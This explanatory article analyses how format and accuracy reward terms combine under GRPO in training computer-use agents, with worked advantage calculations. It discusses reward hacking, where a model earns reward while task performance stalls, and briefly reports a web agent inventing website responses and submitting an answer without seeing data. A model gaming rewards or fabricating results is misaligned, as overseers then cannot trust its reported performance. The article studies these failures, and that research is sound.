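# Format and accuracy terms in the reinforcement learning of computer-use agents, and whether models optimise the easier one

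## How computer-use agents are trained with rewards

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, as a person does. It takes in a screenshot, then clicks, types, scrolls or drags. Researchers also call it a GUI (graphical user interface) agent. It is built around a vision-language model, a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text. Other software turns that text into mouse and keyboard events.

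Developers often train computer-use agents by reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, a program gives it a numerical reward, and the training algorithm makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward is often a composite of several scores. A format term checks whether the output has the structure a program needs to parse it, and an accuracy term checks whether the action is right. Models usually learn the structure much more easily than the choice of action, which raises the worry that a model will earn the format reward while its accuracy lags or even falls.

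The best agents' performance depends heavily on the platform. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in November, tested nine models on 300 long tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with an average success rate of 68.5%, compared with 77.3% for people. On Linux, all three frontier models beat the human rate of 74.6%, but on iOS the best of the three reached 41.7%, compared with 75.2% for people. Several developers also report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a set of Linux desktop tasks, according to *cua-speedrun* (2026). Its successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), raises the average task from under 30 agent steps to over 250, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 72.6% for that model on the new benchmark.

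Small models perform far worse. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters completed no tasks. The first two papers to use format terms for interface agents, both from 2025, trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so their results come from weaker systems than today's top-ranked ones.

### From screenshot to click

*UI-R1* (Lu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest kind of step. The model receives a phone screenshot and an instruction such as "Click the menu icon in the top left corner". The prompt lists five permitted actions (click, open an app, scroll, go back, enter text) and specifies that the reasoning goes between think tags, followed by the final answer between answer tags. A good reply might note between the think tags that the menu icon is the three-line symbol near the top edge. It would then give the action "click" and a coordinate between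 the answer tags, say [48, 112], meaning 48 pixels from the left and 112 from the top.

The reply is still only text at this point, and a program has to find the action in it before anything can happen on the screen. In the set-up of Shen and colleagues, the program splits each reply into a short reflection, which it stores without executing, and an executable block, which it passes to a controller. The controller validates the format and then performs the click, keystroke or touch. If validation fails, the controller does not act, however well the model has understood the screen.

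Failures of this kind still occur. *WebFovea* (2026) reports two, both unrelated to reasoning, in a web agent tested on live sites. Sometimes the model wrote the rest of the episode in a single reply, including invented responses from the website, and in one case it submitted an answer at the first step without having seen any data. At other times it added end-of-turn markers to its replies, and the software typed them into search boxes. Every reply became part of the history given to the model, so the markers were in its input at each later step.

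Training code usually treats a reply it can't parse as a wrong one. In *Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (2026), for example, a reply with missing fields or broken JSON (a common notation for structured data) counts as an invalid action and earns an action reward of zero. An accuracy term therefore already requires a parsable reply. Adding a separate format term also rewards well-formed replies whose action is wrong.

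The format term also rewards the model for writing out its reasoning in think tags, though a click needs only an action name and a coordinate. Lu and colleagues required the tags because, in a simple experiment, agents that wrote out their reasoning had outperformed agents that answered directly by about 6%.

### Where the pair of terms came from

The model for all this was a system for mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek-AI released *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which reported that reinforcement learning could produce strong reasoning without human-written examples of it. The first model in the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, learned from two rule-based rewards. The accuracy reward compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran a program against test cases. The format reward checked that the model had put its reasoning inside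 think tags. DeepSeek-AI added the two with equal weight. (The paper's introduction describes the reward as resting solely on correct final answers, which the formula a few pages later contradicts.)

During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That result made the method attractive, and it was easy to copy because it needs only a list of problems with checkable answers and a few lines of code to check them.

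Interface researchers adopted the format and accuracy terms within months. Lu and colleagues published their version in March 2025, and *GUI-R1* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) followed in April. Both replaced the answer key with a reference action, the action recorded for a given screenshot. The accuracy term now had several parts, since an action can have the right type but the wrong position. The format term stayed almost the same and kept the think tags. *GUI-Libra* (2026) and *PRO-CUA* (2026) still use both terms, with one reward for a reply that parses and another for an action that matches the reference.

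### Group Relative Policy Optimization

DeepSeek-AI trained its models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers training computer-use agents also adopted. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, uses a critic, an additional model that estimates the expected reward. GRPO removes the critic and evaluates each reply relative to other replies to the same prompt.

1. The current model writes a group of *G* different replies to one prompt. DeepSeek-AI used 16.
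2. The reward function scores each reply, which gives the rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each score.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This yields the advantage of reply *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

5. It adjusts the model's parameters so that replies with a positive advantage become more likely and replies with a negative advantage less likely.

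Suppose a group has four replies and only one is right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The right reply gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58.

The update in the last step maximises an objective that *DeepSeek-R1* gives in this form:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big)\right]$$

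Here ρ_i is the probability of reply *i* under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Raising ρ_i increases the objective when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. Clipping removes the gain from moving ρ_i far from 1 in the direction that increases the objective. The last term, weighted by β, penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek-AI replaced this copy with the latest model every 400 steps.

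The model learns which replies to prefer only from differences in reward within the group. If all replies earn the same reward, whether they are all perfect or all hopeless, every numerator is zero. Luo and colleagues therefore had a base model answer each candidate example ten times and threw out the examples it always or never got right. *HybridCUA* (2026), which trains agents on running desktops, filters out groups whose rewards do not differ. The same applies to a single term in a summed reward. If every reply in the group earns the same points from that term, those points raise the mean by as much as they raise each score, so they cancel when the mean is subtracted.

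### Recorded steps and live episodes

GRPO works with any reward, and interface researchers have used it on two quite different kinds of experience.

In the early papers, models trained on single recorded steps. Each example consists of a screenshot, an instruction and a reference action. The model proposes an action, and a program compares it with the reference without executing it. A click usually counts as correct if the proposed point falls inside the box around the correct element. Finding that point from the instruction is called grounding. Such training needs little data. Lu and colleagues used 136 examples, and Luo and colleagues used 3,000. It also avoids the delays and risks of acting in a real interface, where one step takes half a second to two seconds and a mistaken action may delete a file or buy something, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu,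 Liu and colleagues, 2026).

Software often offers several routes to the same result, but a recording contains only one. A rule that compares an agent's actions with a recording may give low rewards to valid alternatives, as *PRO-CUA* acknowledges. It also cannot score states from failed attempts, which have no verified reference action. "Accuracy" in these experiments means agreement with a recording, which is related to completing the task but not the same.

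Training on live episodes does not rely on a recording. The agent works in a virtual machine, an emulated phone or a browser until it declares the task finished or runs out of steps. An evaluator then inspects what the agent has left behind, such as the saved spreadsheet, the calendar entry or the contents of the shopping cart. The resulting score, called an outcome reward, depends on the final state and not on the steps taken to reach it. Shen and colleagues, whose benchmark uses the same principle, write it as *R*(τ) = *g*(*s*_T), where τ is the whole attempt, *s*_T the final state and *g* the evaluator. According to *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026), a 2025 method named ARPO was the first to combine GRPO with outcome rewards for long interface tasks. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent family of agents, trained by having the model make a group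 of fresh attempts at each task, scoring the results with executable checks and comparing the attempts within the group. The training starts from tasks on which trial attempts had different outcomes.

In principle, an outcome reward makes a format term unnecessary, since an agent whose replies never parse will never complete a task. But outcome rewards are sparse. Hu and colleagues describe the typical case as a reward of 1 on completion and 0 at every step before it, over episodes of 50 to 200 steps. A single number at the end does not directly show which actions were good, which is the problem *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) starts from. Developers therefore add rewards for individual steps, so the total again combines points that are easy to earn with points that are hard to earn.

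*Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation* (2026) describes a training run on live iPhone apps in which an automatic judge gave 1 point for each successful step and a second judge gave 10 for completing the task. Episodes could last up to 30 steps. An attempt that failed after 20 approved steps could therefore earn 20 points, while one that succeeded in five earned 15. The researchers concluded that a trajectory's advantage within its group depended largely on its accumulated step credit, and less on whether it had completed the task.

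Many projects now combine offline and online training. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) first trained its agent offline, with rule-based rewards for single actions, and then in a running mobile environment, where a reward model scored the whole attempt.

### Saturation, displacement and reward hacking

The claim that a model "optimises the format reward" can mean several things, and some of them are harmless.

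The mildest case is saturation, where nearly all replies receive the full format reward, so it no longer separates them. Luo and colleagues saw this in their training curves, where the format reward converged quickly and the differences between replies in the later stages came mainly from the accuracy reward. This is a good result given how GRPO computes advantages. The model has learned to write parsable replies, so the format points cancel and it only has the action left to learn. An early, steep rise in the format curve alongside a slow rise in the accuracy curve is therefore not evidence of harm.

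Displacement is a stronger claim: accuracy ends lower than it would have without the easier term, or with a smaller weight on it. Showing this takes a second run with the term removed or reduced, because accuracy may rise throughout a single run and still finish below the level it could have reached. DeepSeek-AI made such a comparison for a different easy term. Its early model mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so the laboratory added a reward for the share of words in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this reward slightly degraded performance. The laboratory kept it because people preferred the more readable text, so developers can accept displacement knowingly.

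In reward hacking, the reward rises while performance on the intended task falls or stays poor. To detect it, researchers need a measure of performance that is independent of the reward. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to hacking in large-scale training. For the same reason, it used a learned model of human preferences only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps of a later stage. A rule that checks for tags is harder to hack than a learned judge, but it can still be hacked, because a program that checks only for the tags will accept any text between them.

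## How the two terms are written and combined

A reward function for an interface agent is a short program that reads a reply and returns a number. Researchers have handled format in four ways. Some give correct format a point that counts as much as a point for the action, and some add a format score with a smaller weight. One group subtracts a point when the format is broken, and another records a format score but doesn't use it in training. The published designs below come from university groups and research teams at vivo, OPPO, Huawei, Kuaishou and Microsoft. None comes from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so they do not show how those companies reward their commercial agents.

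### What the format check accepts

Lu and colleagues use one of the simplest format checks, which looks for the think and answer tags. *PRO-CUA* includes a stricter rule-based baseline, modelled on GUI-Libra. This baseline checks for both pairs of tags, then tries to parse the answer as a JSON object with fields for the action type, a description, any text to enter and a point on the screen. A missing bracket reduces the format score to 0.

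*ColorAgent* (Li, Lin et al., 2025) requires three parts in each reply from its phone agent: the reasoning, a short description of the action in ordinary language, and the action itself in JSON. The program checks that all three parts are present and that the JSON parses, but it does not compare the parts with each other. A reply could therefore describe pressing the search button, give a scroll as its action, and still earn the format point.

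Some format terms do not involve reasoning. *GUI-C²* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that only locates elements on the screen. The model writes a click point and a box around the target, with no reasoning before them, and earns the format point if the scoring program can read both.

The strictest check belongs to Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent World Model in the Wild*. Their agents, called WildAWM, work through the screen, the command line and other software tools, and the program checks every turn of an attempt. A turn fails if any of these is true:

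- The reply reaches the limit of 8,192 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).
- The reasoning block has an extra opening tag, or its closing tag is missing, repeated or misplaced.
- The tool call does not parse, or it names a tool that does not exist.
- The output is empty.

The first condition makes this partly a check on length, since a model that reasons without stopping will fail even if every tag so far is correct. A reply cut off because the whole attempt has filled the model's context window does not count as a failure.

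### How the program scores the action

The action type is the simplest part. The program compares the predicted name ("click", "scroll") with the name in the reference action and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *MobileForge* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first translates different names for the same action into a standard set, so a model is not marked down for using a synonym.

For clicks, most designs use the box test. For a predicted point (*x*, *y*) and a box running from (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*₂, *y*₂), it is

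$$R_{\text{point}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 \le x \le x_2 \text{ and } y_1 \le y \le y_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Earlier work on locating objects in images had models draw a box and rewarded them for how much it overlapped the true box. Lu and colleagues chose the point test because an agent needs to perform the right action, and a click anywhere on a button does that.

A box test treats a click one pixel outside the button like a click on the other side of the screen. Distance scores avoid this. *HiconAgent* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores a click as 1 − *d*, where *d* is the distance between the predicted and recorded points. To be comparable with terms worth 0 or 1, *d* has to be a fraction of the screen, not a number of pixels. When the reference is a box, Liu and colleagues give a click inside it 1, and outside it the score falls with the distance from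 the centre, measured in box diagonals. When the reference is a single point, they use max(0, 1 − *d*/50) on a grid that runs from 0 to 1,000, so a click 10 units away scores 0.8 and one 50 or more units away scores 0.

*GUI-C²* mixes a box test with a distance score:

$$R_{\text{click}} = 0.6\,h + 0.4\,e^{-\beta u^{2}}$$

Here *h* is 1 if the click falls inside the target box and 0 if it misses. The second part gives up to 0.4 for closeness, where *u* is the distance to the target divided by a length that depends on the box. The constant β sets how quickly that credit decreases as *u* grows.

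Typed text needs some tolerance, since "flights to Delhi" and "Delhi flights" may do equally well in a search field. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of the predicted words that occur in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference words that occur in the prediction):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

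The *PRO-CUA* baseline gives full credit when the word-level F1 is above 0.5, and Luo and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues use the same threshold. Serious mistakes can therefore get full credit. If the reference is "cheap flights to Delhi" and the model types "flights to Brussels", two of the model's three words match, so precision is 0.67, and two of the four reference words appear, so recall is 0.5. F1 is then 0.57, and a search for the wrong city earns full credit. Liu and colleagues use F1 itself as the score, so the same mistake would earn 0.57 of the credit for the text.

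For swipes and scrolls, the program usually compares only the direction. For actions with no argument to check, such as going back, several designs give the credit for the argument automatically.

These comparisons also depend on where the reference came from. *ColorAgent* partly addresses the problem of recordings that contain only one of several valid routes. The researchers used a large vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to search the training data for steps with more than one right answer, such as opening an app by its icon or with a direct command. They gave the verified alternatives the same reward as the recorded action, accepting that this might slightly lower scores on benchmarks that recognise only one answer.

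Liu and colleagues take their reference actions from the agent's own attempts, not from human recordings, after an AI critic has judged which steps were reasonable. One version of the critic, with Gemini 3.1 Pro making the final decision, agreed with reference labels on 86.5% of steps. A version built entirely on the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B agreed on 71.4%. The reward counts an action as accurate if it matches a step the critic approved, and some of those steps were wrong.

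### Plain sums

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. Lu and colleagues write the reward for UI-R1 as

$$R = R_T + R_C + R_F$$

where the terms stand for action type, click coordinate and format. Each is 0 or 1, so a perfect click earns 3. A model that replies in the right format and chooses to click, but clicks the wrong thing, still earns 2.

The same paper describes a more efficient version of the agent, trained in two stages, and the first stage adds a fourth term for length. The program sets a length budget for each question:

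$$L_{\text{budget}} = p\,L_{\text{correct}} + (1-p)\,L_{\text{max}}$$

Here *p* is the share of sampled replies that were correct, *L*_correct is the average length of those correct replies, and *L*_max is the longest reply allowed. The budget is close to *L*_correct when the model usually gets a question right, and larger when it usually fails.

The length term then depends on λ, the reply's departure from that budget as a fraction of the budget. A correct reply earns max(0.5 − 0.5λ, 0.1) and an incorrect one min(0.9λ − 0.1, −0.1). At half the budget, λ is −0.5, so a correct reply gains 0.75 and an incorrect one loses 0.55. Length, like format, is easy for a model to control, but a reply gains from being short only if it is also correct, while the format term in the same sum does not depend on correctness.

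Zhou and colleagues also use a plain sum for HiconAgent:

$$r = r^{f} + r^{t} + r^{v}$$

The terms are format, action type and action value, where "value" means the text, direction or position that goes with the action. The formula resembles UI-R1's, but it scores clicks by distance, so correcting a click that is off by a tenth of the screen raises the value term only from 0.9 to 1. A reply that breaks the format loses a full point, ten times as much, and may also lose credit because the program cannot parse the action. Although the coefficients are equal, most of the reward differences between well-formed replies may be small fractions of the format point.

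### Weighted sums

Luo and colleagues put explicit weights on the two terms in GUI-R1:

$$R = \alpha R_{f} + \beta R_{\text{acc}}, \qquad R_{\text{acc}} = R_{\text{act}} + R_{\text{point}} + R_{\text{text}}$$

The accuracy term adds three scores of 0 or 1, for action type, click point and input text, so its maximum is 3. The format term's maximum is 1. If α and β were equal, format would make up only a quarter of the highest possible reward. Comparing coefficients across papers requires knowing the range of the terms they multiply.

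*ColorAgent* has a narrower accuracy term:

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

*R*_acc is 1 if the action type and all its parameters are correct and 0 otherwise, so a click in the wrong place scores the same as an unnecessary scroll. Format accounts for a sixth of the maximum reward of 1.2. The all-or-nothing rule matters as much here as format's low weight, because it removes the point that UI-R1 gives for choosing the right action type but the wrong position.

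The rule-based baseline in *PRO-CUA* reaches almost the same result with a product:

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{fmt}} + 0.9\,(r_{\text{type}} \times r_{\text{value}} \times r_{\text{ground}})$$

The three factors cover the action type, the typed text and the click position. Each is 0 or 1, so one mistake makes the whole product 0. If an action has no text or position, the program sets the corresponding factor to 1 so that the missing part does not make the product 0. Because the factors are multiplied, this default earns nothing unless the other factors are also 1, whereas adding them would award a point for it regardless. A well-formed reply with the wrong action earns 0.1, a tenth of the maximum.

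*GUI-C²* gives format the same small weight but keeps partial credit for the location:

$$R = 0.1\,R_{\text{fmt}} + 0.6\,R_{\text{click}} + 0.3\,R_{\text{IoU}}$$

The last term, intersection over union (IoU), is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A click inside the target contributes at least 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6), even with no credit for closeness. A reply whose click and box are both far from the target scores about 0.1, nearly all of it for format.

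When the model in *GUI-C²* predicts a small box, the software crops the screenshot around the predicted click and queries the model again, up to two times. *GUI-C²* uses a separate reward for these extra stages, with no format term. This reward is based only on the quality of the click, with a bonus if it improves on the best earlier stage and a deduction if it gets worse.

### A penalty for broken format

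WildAWM learns from whole attempts at a task. At the end of an attempt, a program checks the state of the computer and the agent's final answer against a list of *N* yes-or-no criteria. One of the tasks asks the agent to choose a surge protector, put it in a shopping cart, write a note and message a colleague. Wang and colleagues define the reward for such an attempt as

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if any turn fails the format check} \\ \min\left\{1,\ V + \frac{0.1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i\right\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

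Each *v*ᵢ is 1 if the attempt meets criterion *i*. *V* is the product of these values, so it is 1 only for a completed task. An attempt that meets two criteria out of four earns 0.05, and a completed one earns 1. Good format earns nothing by itself, but the attempt ends at the first format failure and scores −1. An agent could fill the cart correctly, write the note, then misspell a tool's name and score less than one that did nothing useful but made no format errors.

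A format penalty and a format bonus can have the same effect under GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so adding the same number to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged. Adding 1 to every reward gives a format failure 0, a well-formed but unsuccessful attempt between 1 and 1.1, and a success 2. That is essentially one point for format plus one for completing the task, the equal weighting that DeepSeek-AI used. The practical difference is that the format point is harder to get in WildAWM, which requires every reply to be well formed over as many as 256 turns, whereas Lu and colleagues require only one well-formed reply.

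Wang and colleagues also change how the algorithm treats the penalty. Only the turn that failed contributes to the update, so the model does not learn to avoid the sensible actions that came before it. If every attempt at a task ends in a format failure, ordinary GRPO would give them all an advantage of 0, and the model would learn nothing from them. The researchers instead assign each attempt −1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of attempts, so with four attempts each gets −0.5. They introduced this rule because this situation is common early in training, when the agent has to keep to the format over a long attempt.

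### A format score outside the reward

Liu and colleagues log a format score for malformed tool calls but leave it out of MobileForge's reward:

$$R = 0.2\,r_{\text{type}} + 0.8\,r_{\text{type}}\,S$$

*S* is the score for the action's argument, such as the click position or the typed text. It counts only if the action type is right. A reply that the program cannot parse earns 0.

The formula still encourages valid syntax, because output with invalid syntax gets no points. It doesn't directly encourage the model to write more than the action. The prompt for one of the two base models specifies a block of reasoning, a tool call and a short conclusion, but the formula gives no points for the reasoning or the conclusion.

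Leaving out the format term was probably a small risk here. Before training, the two base models already completed 40.5% and 56.0% of the tasks in AndroidWorld, a phone-use benchmark, on the first attempt. They could not have done that without producing mostly parsable actions. A model that starts with few parsable replies would be a harder test of training without the term.

### The same three replies under four rewards

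The menu icon example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the icon's box runs from 24 to 72 pixels across and from 88 to 136 pixels down. One reply follows the required format and clicks inside the box, at [48, 112]. A second also follows the format but clicks on a search button at [300, 112]. A third has the right coordinate but leaves out a bracket, so the action does not parse.

| Reward design | Right click, valid syntax | Wrong click, valid syntax | Right click, broken syntax |
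|---|---:|---:|---:|
| UI-R1, plain sum | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| ColorAgent, weighted sum | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| WildAWM, penalty | 1 | 0 to just under 0.1 | −1 |
| MobileForge, no format term | 1 | 0.2, plus any credit for distance | 0 |

The table's entries for WildAWM apply if this click is the last of the attempt and determines whether the task succeeds. An earlier wrong click would not by itself lower the reward if the agent later recovered.

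The zeros in the last column are correct only if the program extracts nothing from a broken reply. Liu and colleagues specify this rule, but the UI-R1 formula alone does not. A more lenient program could search the text for anything that looks like an action and a coordinate. Under UI-R1, it would then give the third reply 2 points, one for the type and one for the position, which is the same score as the wrong click. Two teams using the same published formula could therefore train their models on different rewards because their parsers differ.

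The second reply earns two thirds of the maximum under UI-R1, a sixth under ColorAgent and a fifth under MobileForge. MobileForge has no format term and gives those points for choosing the right type of action, here a click, which is also easier than finding the right place. ColorAgent and MobileForge both give the reply 0.2, but for different things. If the model had scrolled instead, it would have kept its 0.2 under ColorAgent and earned nothing under MobileForge.

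All four designs rank the broken reply last, even though the model found the icon. This order makes sense for training an agent whose actions have to run, but it doesn't reflect the harm each mistake could do. On a live computer, a reply that fails to parse usually leaves the screen unchanged, while a well-formed click on the wrong button might send a message or delete a file.

### Why designers include a format term

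One reason, which Lu and colleagues gave for requiring think tags, is to make the model reason before it acts. Luo and colleagues likewise describe structured reasoning and answers as important to the model's improvement during training.

Lu and colleagues' own later results weaken that argument for simple clicks. In the second stage of training their efficient version, they removed the think tags and had the model answer directly. It averaged 89.2% accuracy on ScreenSpot, a test of locating interface elements, compared with 83.3% for the original. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the tags, because the efficient version was also trained on about 2,000 examples instead of 136. But it shows that a model can locate elements well without written reasoning. The researchers concluded that reasoning is not essential for this kind of task, in which case a format term that requires think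 tags rewards text the task may not need.

The other common reason for a format term is that software must be able to execute the reply. *ColorAgent* uses the term to encourage replies that people can interpret and software can run, and *GUI-C²* uses it to stabilise the parsing of actions. Wang and colleagues report lower scores on two benchmarks when they trained without the format penalty. They conjecture that this is because a format signal is particularly important for agents that use graphical interfaces, where the software must parse an action before it can affect the screen.

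An accuracy term that gives unreadable replies nothing already rewards valid syntax, so the need to execute replies does not by itself explain why format should earn separate points. The separate term helps most when no reply in a group has the right action, which is most likely at the start of training or on hard tasks. The accuracy scores may then all be 0, and only the format term can distinguish replies the software could run from those it couldn't. This benefit disappears once the model reliably writes valid replies.

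Several designers anticipated that format might count for too much. *GUI-C²* keeps the format weight low so that format does not dominate click accuracy, and *PRO-CUA* gives a similar reason for its weight of 0.1. A low weight limits how much of the total reward a model can earn through format, but it does not reduce format's effect on training proportionally, because GRPO divides the reward differences within each group by the group's standard deviation.

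## What group scoring does to a summed reward: a worked calculation

GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so the effect of a format weight of 0.2 depends on the group, and can be anything from negligible to determining the whole update.

### One group of eight

Suppose a model writes eight replies to one screenshot. One is well-formed with the right action, five are well-formed with the wrong action, and two are malformed. The reward is GUI-R1's weighted sum, α times the format term plus β times the accuracy term. For simplicity, the accuracy term is all-or-nothing, and a malformed reply earns 0 from both terms.

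With α = 0.2 and β = 0.8, the correct reply gets a reward of 1, each well-formed wrong reply gets 0.2 and each malformed one gets 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.296. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +2.54, −0.17 and −0.85, respectively. GRPO therefore makes the correct reply more likely and the other seven less likely, with the largest decrease for the malformed ones.

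Swapping the weights changes the rewards to 1, 0.8 and 0. The mean rises to 0.625, and the advantages become +1.02, +0.48 and −1.70. The five wrong replies now have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely.

| Format weight α | Accuracy weight β | Correct | Well-formed, wrong | Malformed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | +2.62 | −0.28 | −0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | +2.54 | −0.17 | −0.85 |
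| 1/3 | 2/3 | +2.31 | 0 | −1.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.88 | +0.21 | −1.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | +1.02 | +0.48 | −1.70 |

The correct reply ranks first in every row, so a heavy format weight never makes a wrong action preferable to a right one. But it shrinks the margin between them, from 2.70 in the second row to 0.55 in the last. In the last row, the five wrong replies also have a combined advantage of about 2.4, more than twice that of the one correct reply.

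The update mostly strengthens what those five have in common. If they click in five different places, they share mainly the tags and the JSON. If they all click the same wrong button, the update strengthens that click as well.

### When a wrong reply gains

The table's turning point, at α = 1/3, follows from a short calculation. Let *f* be the share of replies that are well-formed and *c* the share that are correct. The group's mean reward is α*f* + β*c*, and a well-formed wrong reply earns α. The difference is

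$$\alpha - (\alpha f + \beta c) = \alpha(1-f) - \beta c$$

Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this number but not its sign. A well-formed wrong reply therefore gains whenever

$$\alpha(1-f) > \beta c$$

Multiplying both sides by the group size turns the shares into counts, so α times the number of malformed replies must exceed β times the number of correct ones. With two malformed replies and one correct one, the format weight α must be more than half the accuracy weight β.

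With the equal format and accuracy weights of *DeepSeek-R1*, wrong but well-formed replies score above the group average whenever malformed replies outnumber correct ones. With ColorAgent's weights of 0.2 for format and 1 for accuracy, this takes more than five malformed replies for each correct one. With the *PRO-CUA* baseline's weights of 0.1 and 0.9, it takes more than nine, which can't happen in a group of eight that contains a correct reply.

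The threshold rises steeply during training. When a model writes 60% of its replies in the right format and gets 5% of its actions right, training on a typical group reinforces wrong actions in the right format if the format weight is more than an eighth of the accuracy weight. Once those figures reach 98% and 30%, the format weight would have to be more than 15 times the accuracy weight. Any such reinforcement should therefore be concentrated early in training and on tasks the model can barely do. Luo and colleagues trained GUI-R1 under several weightings, which partly tests how much the choice matters in practice.

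### Groups with no correct reply

If no reply in the group has the right action, *c* is 0 and the condition holds for any positive format weight, provided at least one reply is malformed. The size of the weight then doesn't matter.

Take six well-formed wrong replies and two malformed ones. The rewards are α and 0, the mean is 0.75α and the standard deviation is 0.433α. Since α appears in both the numerator and the denominator, it cancels, and the advantages are +0.58 and −1.73 whether α is 0.8 or 0.01. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, give the general formula for a group of *n* replies in which *K* earn the higher of two rewards:

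$$A_{\text{high}} = \sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}}, \qquad A_{\text{low}} = -\sqrt{\frac{K}{n-K}}$$

Neither expression contains a weight. A well-formed reply with a wrong action gets +2.65 if the other seven replies are malformed, the same score a correct reply gets if the other seven are well-formed but wrong.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) point out in *CorrGRPO* that the standard deviation scales every reply in a group by the same factor, which leaves the relative weights of the terms unchanged. The algorithm loses those weights only when it adds up updates from different prompts. At α = 0.2, GRPO multiplies the reward differences by about 3.4 in the original group of eight and by about 11.5 in the group with no correct reply, so the squared advantages sum to 8 in both. A prompt the model cannot solve therefore contributes as much to the update as one it sometimes solves, and its whole contribution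 concerns format.

A format term can also defeat a common safeguard. HybridCUA discards groups whose rewards are all equal, which would normally remove a group in which every attempt failed. If the filter uses a total that includes format points, one malformed reply is enough to keep such a group in the training data.

In real code the cancellation is not quite exact, because implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a common value, a format weight of 0.001 would still produce about 81% of the full advantage in the example above, so shrinking the weight is not a practical fix.

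*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested the same cancellation with a different small reward. The agents worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and received a bonus for improving their predictions of what they would observe next. Wang proved that the bonus's coefficient cancels when every attempt in a group fails and the bonus accounts for most of the remaining differences. In training, coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 produced peak advantages of roughly 7 to 9, with no trend as the coefficient increased. Values that large are possible because the software pooled up to 200 individual steps in one group. All three runs collapsed, ending with success rates of 0% or 1%. Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored baseline performance.

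The same experiments also included a penalty of 0.1 for invalid actions, which is closer to a format term than the prediction bonus is. The penalty applied to every agent, including the baseline agents that had no prediction bonus. GRPO amplified it in all-fail groups in the same way, yet no baseline run collapsed. Amplification explains how a tiny term can affect training as strongly as a large one, but whether that effect is harmful depends on what the term rewards.

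When every reply is well-formed, the format points cancel and only the accuracy term affects the advantages. With one correct reply and seven wrong ones, the correct reply gets an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong reply gets −0.38, for any positive accuracy weight.

### Different rewards, same advantage

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, describe the loss of information in more general terms. Their example has two replies and two yes-or-no rewards of equal weight, so each reply's total is 0, 1 or 2. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and +0.7071. It gives the same pair for totals of 0 and 2, and again for 1 and 2. (These figures use the sample standard deviation, which divides by *n* − 1. The group of eight above uses the population version, which divides by *n* and would give −1 and +1 here.)

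With format and accuracy as the two rewards, totals of 0 and 1 compare a malformed reply with a well-formed wrong one. Totals of 1 and 2 compare a wrong action with a right one, and totals of 0 and 2 compare a malformed reply with a correct one. GRPO gives the same pair of advantages in all three cases, because any two unequal rewards produce that pair. Fixing the format therefore counts as much as choosing the right action, and changing the weights makes no difference.

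Group scoring can also lose information within a single group. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that GRPO cannot distinguish two replies with the same weighted sum, even if different terms produced it. This happens in UI-R1 when the parser is lenient, because a well-formed wrong click and a malformed right one then receive the same reward.

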